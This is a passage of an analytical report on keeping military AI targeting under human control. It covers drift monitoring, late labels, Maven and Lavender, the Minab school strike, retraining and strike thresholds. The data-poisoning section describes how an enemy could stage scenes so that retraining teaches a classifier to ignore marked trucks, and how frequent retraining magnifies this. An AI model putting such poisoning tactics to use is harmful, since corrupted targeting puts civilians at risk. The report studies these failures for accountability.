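| 6 | 201 | 12 | 36 |
| 7 | 195 | 18 | 54 |
| 8 | 203 | 10 | 64 (alarm) |

If the daily counts normally have a standard deviation of 14, none of these days would look strange by itself. But the shortfalls add up, and their sum crosses the limit on the eighth day. A sudden drop to 67 flags would add 146 to the sum and set off the alarm the same day. In either case, the alarm doesn't show why the count fell.

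A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. If the counts are independent and normally distributed, a limit of 56 takes about eight days on average to catch a lasting fall of 14 flags a day, and produces a false alarm about every 335 days. A limit of 42 cuts the delay to about six days but produces a false alarm about every 118 days. With a limit of 70, the delay is about ten days and false alarms come about every 930 days.

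At a limit of 56, each monitor would give about one false alarm a year, so a headquarters that ran 50 of them would get one about every week. Market days and storms in real traffic would add more. Somebody has to decide how many wasted investigations to accept for two days' earlier warning, which depends on what the enemy could do in those two days.

### True labels that come late or never

Monitoring precision, recall or the error rate requires labels that record what each vehicle really was. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late labels in a simulated mental-health application that made 300 predictions a day. A detector was set to fire when precision fell more than 5 percent below its starting level. When labels arrived immediately, it fired soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it fired several steps late, each step covering about 1.7 days.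 With delays of months to years, it never fired during the simulation. Monitors that needed no labels were also unreliable. Their alerts were sporadic while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and some came before anything had changed.

In war, many labels are never collected. Nobody stops the unflagged vehicles to inspect them, and a strike may destroy the evidence of what it hit. Investigators can supply some of the missing labels afterwards, but Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

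The labels that do arrive are a skewed sample. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, analysts who use the Pentagon's main targeting platform review and validate the labels that AI models produce. This review can reveal false alarms but not vehicles that the model missed, because those have no label to check. The review may also be cursory. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If monitoring software treated these clicks as true labels, the model would appear nearly perfect.

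Prati and de Faria show that auditing a random share of cases avoids the skew but gives a smaller sample. They also test replacing missing labels with the model's own scores, adjusted to match the labels that have already arrived. This recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity. If nearly all labels arrive too late to count, the estimate depends almost entirely on the model's adjusted scores, which makes it a poor check on the model.

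An enemy can also try to keep the data looking normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this in payment fraud, where criminals change their methods but preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. A detector that monitors only the inputs cannot catch them, because the distribution of the inputs, *P(X)*, stays the same. If an enemy moved ammunition in ordinary buses, that would also go undetected, at least until someone searched a bus. An enemy with access to the training data could also corrupt it.

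Input monitors can also raise alarms over changes that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations. With thousands of camera frames a day, a test could easily detect something as trivial as a slightly dirty lens. Still, *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats a change in inputs as a possible early sign of concept drift before the labels arrive. This is reasonable as long as people treat the alarm as a reason to look more closely.

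### Changes that the sensors cannot register

Suppose a ceasefire takes effect at noon. Five minutes later, the same trucks are on the same road and the classifier is as accurate as it was that morning. *P(X, Y)* is unchanged, so no test on the drone video could detect the ceasefire, even with perfect labels. But an alert should now lead to a different response. A new political aim could have the same effect. If the government offers the enemy safe passage out of the valley, the withdrawing trucks look just like the ones the unit was trying to stop.

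Software could learn of such changes from other sources. A program that scans orders and news reports might well detect the ceasefire before the analyst on shift does. Someone would still have to work out what the ceasefire's terms mean for the classifier, for example whether the unit may keep tracking resupply convoys.

Some outputs never get a true label, so CUSUM has no errors to add up. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) observes that people can in principle check whether software has correctly identified an enemy vehicle, but a prediction of enemy intent may remain contestable even after the fact. Similarly, a failed plan may still have been the best one available. Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to assess in each decision cycle whether the whole arrangement of people and machines still fits its environment. This may be the best available substitute for CUSUM, but his commentary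 does not test whether they would notice a poor fit in time.

### Maven and the Air Force recogniser

Much of the video that first trained Project Maven's algorithms came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, she said, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not be used to assess battle damage, which removed one possible source of true labels.

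Maven's staff then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and vendors retrained the algorithms. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent began to recover, although Manson says this took time. People can notice an obvious change of environment, such as a move from desert to the Philippines, without a statistical detector. Measuring how far performance has fallen is harder, because a detection score requires images in which somebody has already found the tanks.

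Air Force Times reports that Maven's overall accuracy is about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that it falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. They suggest that people recognised objects better than the software did, but Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, so the gap in those conditions is unknown. Manson adds that Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for humans. The team also objected that comparing the software with people was unfair, because algorithms could search far more territory than any person.

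These figures are too old to describe the software now in use. CSIS says the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the detections, has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but CSIS gives no current accuracy figure. NGA has begun to accredit imagery models against formal criteria, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported two accredited models in 2025.

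Manson describes a newer algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. It came from a large effort since 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. She says that accuracy at sea is still disappointing, and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. Camouflage is still a problem on land. Air Force Times reports that Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage.

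In a US Air Force test, an experimental target recogniser was overconfident when its task and sensor data changed. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view, then several missiles in data from a second sensor looking almost straight down. On the new data, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

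The 90 percent was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes take it for an earlier accuracy rate or for what the Air Force believed. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the test can't show which mattered most. A monitor that relied on confidence scores would have reported that the system was working well, which is why monitors should not rely on them.

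More recent trials have included software that drafts plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment made subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Catching these errors takes expertise, and they would not show up as a drop in a daily count. An official at the experiment expected later versions to make fewer of them.

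### What software and people each detect better

Software is better than people at catching small, steady changes in a number it reads constantly, such as the slow fall in flags over eight days. It is also better at covering large areas. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Automatic change detection compares new images with a known baseline. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), written by a former director of analysis at NGA, describes it as a mature technology. But detecting a new vehicle in a field is different from detecting that the classifier no longer recognises vehicles. Pierson also warns that models trained on static data may quickly become obsolete.

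People are better than software at explaining a change, and at knowing about changes that are not in the data. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, gives an invented example of how the work might be divided. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles because their spacing fits neither attack nor defence. Soldiers then suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, and look for evidence of either. Experience also helps people sense when a result is wrong. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* said that if the software has a narrow use, operators still have a fairly good idea of what its results should look like.

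That advantage depends on people paying attention. Pfaff, drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, warns that attention may fade when people mostly watch displays, and that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking. An analyst who has seen six months of good alerts will have trouble noticing when they first go bad. It would be safer if the software picked a random sample of unflagged vehicles every day and required her to look at them.

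People sometimes fail to use information they already have. In February 2026, a cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school had once stood inside a military compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016, and the school had its own website. Sources told CNN that the strike coordinates came from outdated intelligence. It is not clear that AI selected the target. Former officials blamed outdated data that people had curated.

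The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying a building as a school, and that some targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps could flag such discrepancies. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of records with a map. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, so a check that wrongly flagged 2 percent of them would have given people about 260 false alarms to investigate, or about seven a day.

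## Changing the training data

Once the valley unit knows that its classifier misses trucks in the snow, the software needs a full retraining cycle with new examples. People choose what data to collect, label it, decide what to do with the old data, train the model, compare the new version with the one in use, and release it if it is better. Much of this is engineering, but some of the choices determine who or what the system will treat as a target.

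### One cycle, step by step

The unit starts by choosing what to film. Engineers can work out how many frames they need by training on part of the data and watching how fast the errors fall. The commander should decide where to send the drones, because filming ordinary traffic takes flight time away from looking for an attack. Her choice also affects which vehicles appear in the data. If every flight follows a suspected convoy, the unit will have thousands of frames of military trucks and very few of ambulances or school buses, and the model will have little chance to learn what ambulances and school buses look like in snow.

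Suppose the unit collects 3,000 winter frames and has three people label each one. If each labeller is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97 percent of the time. Majority voting corrects most individual mistakes, but not errors caused by the labelling guidelines. If the guidelines tell labellers to mark every covered truck as military, all three will wrongly label a farmer's covered truck as military.

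The engineers also have 60,000 frames from the summer. Deleting them would probably make the model worse on bare ground, and the snow will melt. A common compromise is to give each frame *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that falls with age, and to adjust the parameters so that the weighted average error is as small as possible:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here ℓ is the error between the model's score and the human label for one frame. If the weight halves every *h* days, a frame that is *a* days old has a weight of 0.5^(*a*/*h*). With summer frames that are 180 days old and winter frames that are new, the choice of *h* makes a large difference:

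| Treatment of old frames | Combined weight of summer frames | Winter share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All frames count equally | 60,000 | 5% |
| Weight halves every 90 days | 15,000 | 17% |
| Weight halves every 30 days | 938 | 76% |
| Engineers delete the summer frames | 0 | 100% |

An engineer would normally pick *h* by trying several values. But the best value depends on how soon the thaw will come and whether the enemy will keep using its white tarpaulins afterwards. An intelligence officer is more likely to know this than an engineer.

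Fitting is the most technical step. Engineers decide whether to start from the old parameters or from scratch, and how many times to run through the data. They make decisions about targets at this step only if they tell the software to count some errors more heavily than others, which would change the objective as well as the data.

Then they compare the two versions on frames that neither has seen. These results are invented:

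| Test frames | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks in snow, found out of 200 | 60 | 170 |
| Military trucks on bare ground, found out of 200 | 180 | 164 |
| Civilian vehicles, wrongly flagged out of 600 | 30 | 24 |
| Ambulances, wrongly flagged out of the 20 among those 600 | 1 | 7 |

The new model classifies 91 percent of the frames correctly, up from 81 percent, and raises fewer false alarms. But it flags seven of the 20 ambulances, perhaps because the winter frames linked large white vehicles with the label "military truck". An engineer who looked only at the totals would miss this and release the model. Twenty is a small sample, but the result is bad enough to need an explanation before release. Deciding whether to accept the new version, and for which uses, means weighing the extra trucks it detects against the risk to ambulances.

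The unit can see this problem only because ambulances have their own label. If the labellers had labelled them "other", the table would not have its last row.

During Project Maven's first deployments, staff completed a cycle in about a day, but they were correcting mistakes that analysts had already spotted. Collecting footage across a whole season, or discovering that the data lacks a rare kind of vehicle, takes longer.

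### Labels as decisions made in advance

Many labels record facts that a second labeller can check, such as whether a truck has six wheels. Labels that describe a role, such as "hostile" or "combatant", require judgment, because a labeller can seldom tell from a photograph what someone is doing or whose side they are on. The problem is worse for software that rates people instead of vehicles, as Israel's Lavender system did with suspected militants.

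Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people settle a moral question before it arises, from realtime control, in which they settle it as it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the eventual situation.

Role labels don't fit this description well. The labeller has time to think but may not know that a decision about force will depend on their label, and the commander who does know may never see the labelling guidelines. It would be odd to say that either decided in advance that a certain kind of pickup was a target, though together they have made it one.

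One remedy is to have labellers record only what is visible ("pickup, mounted gun, two people") and leave judgments about role to someone who knows the situation. This is sound advice, but somebody still has to decide which visible things get a category, and leaving one out has consequences, as the ambulance example shows.

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, argues that accountability begins with the data selected to train a system. Marijan asks states to document decisions throughout a system's life in a form that outsiders can review. For labels, the most useful record would probably be the guidelines and the name of whoever approved them, which would be much shorter and more informative than a list of the people who drew the boxes.

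### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has made collecting training data a national programme. Its Ministry of Defence says it holds millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. According to RBC-Ukraine, these data already train the neural networks that detect ground and air targets in DELTA, the country's battle management system. Euromaidan Press indicates the scale in its headline, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

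On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let its allies train drone software on this material (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Ukrainian companies can also take part under a government resolution (Euromaidan Press, *AI data for autonomous drone development*, 2026). The ministry has set up a platform at its Center for Innovation and Development of Defense Technologies where partners can train models on labelled photographs and video without direct access to the sensitive databases underneath. In return, Ukraine expects faster progress on autonomous systems. CEPA, a think tank, says the offer combines allies' algorithms with Ukrainian experience that no laboratory or peacetime exercise can supply.

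Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership on 24 August 2026 that opens the database of Avengers Labs, Ukraine's military AI platform, for training. Three days later, a defence source confirmed to Janes that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The platform holds images of millions of objects, including tanks and artillery, from thousands of sensors.

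This sharing spreads one retraining cycle over several organisations. Drone crews choose what to film, annotators working under Ukrainian arrangements label it, and a foreign company may train the model. The foreign armed force then decides whether to use the model, and if it does, it also relies on the labels. Both armies in this war drive Soviet-designed tanks, so a label such as "enemy tank" would depend on markings, place and date, and might be of little use in another war. A label for the type of tank would be easier to reuse. An ally that can't browse the whole database will also find it harder to check how consistently the annotators made such distinctions.

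UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, describes footage of drone attacks in which a soldier jumps aside or a driver swerves to avoid the drone. A civilian driver would swerve too, so if annotators label the vehicle as a target, the model may learn to treat swerving as a sign of a target. Labeling it simply as a vehicle avoids specifying who is inside. Civilians are probably scarce in the data, because combat flights mainly record what crews chose to pursue. A soldier who jumps clear in one frame may also be wounded or surrendering in a later one, when the law of war forbids attacking him. A model trained on data that gives him the same label in both frames would not learn that difference.

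The ministry says its database is continuously updated, which is an advantage over an archive from an earlier war. But a drone at the front keeps its old model until somebody trains a new one, decides that it is good enough and loads it. Human control depends more on how often this happens and who has the authority to refuse than on the number of frames, which is little guide to either.

### The old record in Minab

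Outdated data can do harm even when no model has been trained on it. The strike on the school in Minab began with an old entry in a targeting database. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of a military installation, and officers at US Central Command reportedly produced coordinates from that entry without checking it against current imagery.

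An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other warnings were easier to find. The Pentagon's targeting systems had flags marking some Iranian records as outdated, according to a CNN report cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Senior commanders still approved some strikes on targets with outdated records, for what two of CNN's sources called "expediency".

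The backlog also reflected a judgment about which sites to check first. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed sites for later, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which cites CNN. That order is reasonable for protecting American forces, but for protecting civilians, a building that has been on the list for a decade may need checking first, because its use could have changed in that time.

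Early accounts of AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran differ from later ones. In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Image-comparison software might have detected the new walls, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System. Some had expected it to flag outdated information, and nobody could explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

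These accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Some people left a record uncorrected, and others trusted software to catch the error, though it may never have been built to do so. Planners entered the site into Maven, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day, so the software did have some part in the strike. Staff had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to several minutes. None of these accounts describes a model classifying the school as a barracks. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports a similar view of the wider war from former officials, who say the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while people may have been unable to keep up.

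There is therefore strong evidence that outdated target data led to the strike, and reasonably good evidence that over-reliance on AI contributed, though both rely heavily on accounts from anonymous officials. In October 2026 the Pentagon still had not released its report and said the investigation was ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

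In this case, someone needed to correct one database entry, and retraining a model would not have helped. The case also suggests that human control over data is not enough to prevent such errors, because people had that control throughout. An analyst saw the change, software marked old records as old, and commanders who had the authority to wait decided not to.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Its value will depend on whether commanders have to act on its flags, since they were free to disregard earlier ones. A stricter design would remove any record past a certain age from the strike list until a named person had checked it. If each check took two hours, which is a guess, 20 analysts working ten-hour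 days would need ten days to check 1,000 first-day targets. That is longer than the administration wanted to wait, but much shorter than the years the record went uncorrected.

### Data poisoning

An enemy can also try to corrupt the training data on purpose, which is called data poisoning. It might break into a database and change the labels, or stage misleading scenes in front of the cameras. Its aim may be to make the model worse in general or to make it fail when a particular cue appears.

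Suppose the enemy paints a blue stripe on some empty trucks and drives them through a checkpoint every day. Soldiers search the trucks, find nothing and record them as civilian. After the next retraining, the model gives low scores to trucks with blue stripes, and the enemy starts carrying ammunition in them. Every label in the training set was correct, so auditing the labels would not have revealed the problem. The usual comparison between versions might miss it too, because the test frames contain no military trucks with blue stripes.

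Armies retrain models quickly to keep up with the enemy, but this gives the enemy more influence over the result. If 300 of the 3,000 winter frames are misleading, they make up 0.5 percent of the total weight when all frames count equally, and nearly 8 percent when a frame's weight halves every 30 days. Weighting recent frames more heavily helps the model adapt to real changes, but it also makes the model adapt to staged ones, and telling the two apart requires other information.

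Frequent retraining also leaves less time to check the data. A unit that retrains every month has weeks to ask why so many empty trucks have the same stripe, while a unit that retrains every night has only a few hours. The enemy, meanwhile, gets a new attempt each day and can watch which of its trucks the unit stops following. Online learning, in which a system changes its own parameters while in use, may leave no pause for checking.

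Engineers can limit the damage by recording where each frame came from, keeping earlier versions of the model to return to, and capping how much the frames from any one place or day count in training. But the first frames of a new vehicle may all come from one village on one afternoon, and a cap that reduces the effect of a trick will also reduce what the model learns from those frames. Someone who knows the area may be able to tell whether the frames show a trick or a new vehicle, so checking them is a better use of an analyst's time than confirming the label on another ordinary truck.

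When allies pool data, misleading frames in the shared database could reach the models of several countries at once. But more people will be looking for odd results, and a platform that keeps outsiders away from the underlying database gives them fewer chances to tamper with it.

### Automated labels and synthetic data

Labelling takes so much time that developers automate it where they can. Usually, an existing model proposes a label for each frame, software accepts the labels with the highest confidence scores, and people handle the rest. At 15 seconds per frame, people would need almost 4,200 hours to label a million frames. If the software accepts 90 percent of the model's labels, they would need about 420 hours.

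The unchecked labels will contain errors, which tend to cluster on things the old model has not learned to recognise. If 500 of the 900,000 accepted frames showed trucks under white tarpaulins, and the old model confidently mislabelled them all as civilian, a person who audited 1,000 accepted frames at random would have a 57 percent chance of seeing none of these trucks. The new model would then learn the old model's mistake. A filter of this kind would have accepted most of the overconfident Air Force recogniser's errors.

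Automated labelling is therefore safest when the categories are established and the surroundings familiar, and riskiest just after the enemy has changed something. People could use the time it saves to check frames that show new places or vehicles unlike any in the training set, instead of auditing at random.

With synthetic data, developers make the images as well. They may place a three-dimensional model of a truck in a computer-generated landscape, or have a generative model produce the picture. The first method produces exact labels automatically, because the program records where it places the truck. Synthetic images can help developers prepare for conditions that nobody has filmed yet. In September, the valley unit could generate 20,000 frames of military trucks in snow. It could also add several thousand images of ambulances, which rarely appear in combat footage.

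People do much less work in this version of the cycle, but the choices they still make have more effect. Someone has to guess what the enemy's winter camouflage will look like, and a wrong guess will be repeated in 20,000 perfectly labelled frames. Software could also propose the guesses, and vary them far more widely than a designer would. That would reduce the risk of relying on a single guess, but someone would still have to decide which vehicles to include and which of them the system should report.

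Models trained on generated images can also learn features that exist only in those images, such as shadows that are slightly too clean. Testing on real frames would reveal this, but in September there are none of trucks in the snow. The unit would have to field the model without that test or wait for the first snowfall and film passing vehicles.

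## Changing the objectives, limits and thresholds

In the unit's test, the retrained valley classifier found 94 more trucks than the old one and wrongly flagged 12 fewer ordinary civilian vehicles, but it flagged six more ambulances. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to flag an ambulance. If a missed truck and an ordinary false alarm are equally bad, the new model is better only when flagging an ambulance is less than about 18 times as bad as either.

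Engineers could not settle this ratio with more footage. They can test a change to the data against an agreed standard, but a change of objective replaces that standard, so the test results can't show whether the new objective is good.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose a target is valid with probability *p*. Acting on a valid target brings a benefit *B*, and acting on an invalid one brings a cost *C*, both measured against doing nothing. On average, acting is worth:

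*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

It beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which means that *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

| Cost of a wrong action | Act when *p* exceeds | If *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to *B* | 0.5 | Act |
| 9 times *B* | 0.9 | Act |
| 99 times *B* | 0.99 | Do nothing |

The prediction is the same in every row, but the right action changes. The rule also covers the noon ceasefire that no monitor could detect in the drone video. Once the ceasefire starts, hitting a truck has no benefit, so *B* is zero and the threshold rises to 1. In the economists' terms, *p* is the prediction, and *B* and *C* are the judgment.

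Few commanders would put numbers on *B* and *C*, and the law restricts their choice. Under Additional Protocol I, for example, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But every threshold implies a ratio, even if the person who sets it hasn't thought about it. Someone who sets the threshold at a probability of 0.9 accepts one wrong action for every nine right ones among the borderline cases.

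The acceptable ratio of false alarms to detections also depends on what happens after an alert. The valley commander's lower threshold produced ten extra false alarms for every extra truck detected. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes up a minute of an analyst's time, but not if it leads to a strike.

The rule works only with a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. The Air Force's experimental recogniser was overconfident, and was right only about a quarter of the time on new data. If *B* and *C* were equal, a system like that would still act, and would lose half of *B* on average each time it did.

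A threshold may also need to change when nobody's values have. Let *π* be the share of vehicles that are military, and let *L* be how many times more often a given score occurs among military vehicles than among civilian ones. By Bayes' rule, the condition for acting becomes:

*L* > (*C* / *B*) × (1 − *π*) / *π*

If *B* and *C* are equal and 20 percent of the traffic is military, *L* must exceed 4. If the enemy moves most of its trucks elsewhere and the share falls to 2 percent, *L* must exceed 49. The commander's objectives are the same, but she now needs evidence about 12 times as strong.

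Only the first factor, *C*/*B*, is a judgment, so people could set it while software updates the second every night from traffic counts. These updates would need a limit on their total size, like the nightly fuel corrections, because the enemy could send out decoys to raise the estimate of *π* and so lower the evidence required.

High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of a system's decisions are wrong, testers would need about 300 checked cases with no errors. Testers are unlikely to have that many cases just after the enemy has changed its methods.

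### Target classes, areas and time limits

Weapons that select their own targets need further limits. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explains that the US military has restricted such weapons to specific classes of target, whose approved signatures are stored in a library, and has limited where and how long they can search. The CAPTOR mine of 1979, for example, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships.

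Changing one of these limits can make a weapon more dangerous without making it less accurate. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking any given civilian vehicle for a missile launcher, and there are two civilian vehicles per square mile. If it searches 62 square miles, it has a 12 percent chance of making at least one such mistake. Doubling the area raises the chance to 22 percent. The 62 square miles come from the LOCAAS, which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders worried that a larger or longer search would make unintended attacks more likely.

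Many of these limits come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have worked on mission orders that comply with these rules and that both human commanders and unmanned systems can follow. Some rules are much easier to turn into settings than others:

| Order after a truce | Setting to change | What people still have to decide |
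|---|---|---|
| No attacks north of the bridge | Search area | The coordinates |
| Attack only vehicles with visible weapons | Target classes | Whether a gun under a tarpaulin counts |
| Attack only vehicles that show hostile intent | No single setting | Which behaviour shows intent |

Whoever fills in the last row is changing the rule, even if they are a software engineer. If the order reaches the troops at noon but the software isn't updated until six, people and machines will follow different rules all afternoon.

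A rule that lets anyone tighten a limit but requires senior approval to loosen one would suit the valley, where inaction is fairly safe. But on a ship under missile attack, a higher threshold might protect an airliner and let a missile through, so neither raising nor lowering it is safe.

### Doctrine on Aegis ships

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, tracks aircraft and missiles, helps identify them and controls the ship's weapons. Ship combat systems of this type store the context of a mission, such as the likely enemy and its weapons, as "doctrine". Doctrine in this sense is closer to a settings file than to general teaching about how to fight, which is what the word means in most military writing. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines it as a collection of rules for how the system will respond to sensor information. Identification doctrine,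 for instance, sets what further sensor evidence the system needs before it can conclusively identify a target.

People on board help write these settings. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat system manuals, refers to the "manual insertion" of doctrine to adjust and select automated reactions to threats. It also calls for a volume to help personnel develop their ship's doctrine. Neither passage is specific to Aegis, but Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, described similar freedom in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He said that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that the crew decides how far it does so. Crews also tune the system each day to their location and the attack they think most likely. Because there is often no time to approve each step, he expects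 them to rely on "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone stops it.

Suppose a rule lets a ship engage anything that approaches at low altitude faster than 500 knots and does not identify itself as friendly. Then the enemy starts using slow drones, so an officer lowers the minimum speed to 100 knots, without changing the radar or the tracking software. The rule now covers the drones, but near a coast it also covers helicopters and small civilian planes.

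Officers can at least think through such a rule before combat. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames the cognitive overload of commanders facing aircraft and gunboats at once, and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. That is a reason to set rules in advance, as long as someone revises them when the ship moves or the enemy adapts.

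Crews also choose among options that a contractor has built. Lockheed maintains a common software library for several classes of ship, and Calabrese said the company can effectively turn functions on or off for each class.

### Lavender

A rule about who counts as a militant is much harder to check than a speed limit, which can easily be checked against a radar track. In April 2024, Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials.

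One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender alleged that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the training labels had already widened the target class before anyone chose a threshold.

Other revisions concern the threshold. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One of them said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as an operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system also marked police officers and civil defence staff. His remark seems to cover two revisions. Broadening the definition changes who the army is looking for, while lowering the cut-off score reduces how sure it must be that it has found them.

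The army allegedly approved wide use of the system's lists after a check of several hundred names found that the lists were about 90 percent accurate. Even if that figure was correct, the threshold rule would justify acting on the whole list only if the harm of killing a wrongly identified person were less than nine times the benefit of killing a correctly identified one. People near the cut-off would also be less likely to be militants than the average person on the list. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the labellers, the figure would overstate how many were fighters.

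The officers also described hurried reviews. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer would need about 206 hours, roughly a month of work, to review 37,000 names. At ten minutes each, the same review would take more than 6,000 hours. As in the valley, lowering the threshold gives the same reviewers more work.

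The Israeli military rejected this account, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that analysts used a computer system that combined intelligence on suspected militants, but the claims about loose labels, a moving threshold and 20-second reviews depend on anonymous testimony. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them. The testimony is hard to dismiss because it is detailed and comes from several people, but the system's labels, thresholds and logs would be much better evidence.

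### Building intent in beforehand

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a final human approval comes too late. By then, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human few real choices. They say requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would instead build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that apply throughout an operation.

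They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. The low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. If *A*(*f*) is the system's own activity at frequency *f* and *W*(*f*) is the weight it receives, the resulting behaviour is:

*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) *A*(*f*)

In the valley, "keep ammunition off this road" would be a low-frequency aim and would keep its full weight. A sudden turn to chase one truck would be a high-frequency reaction, which the weighting might dampen when civilians are nearby. Annett (2026) argues similarly in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that legal and policy limits work better when built into a model's objectives and escalation thresholds than when applied through occasional outside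 review.

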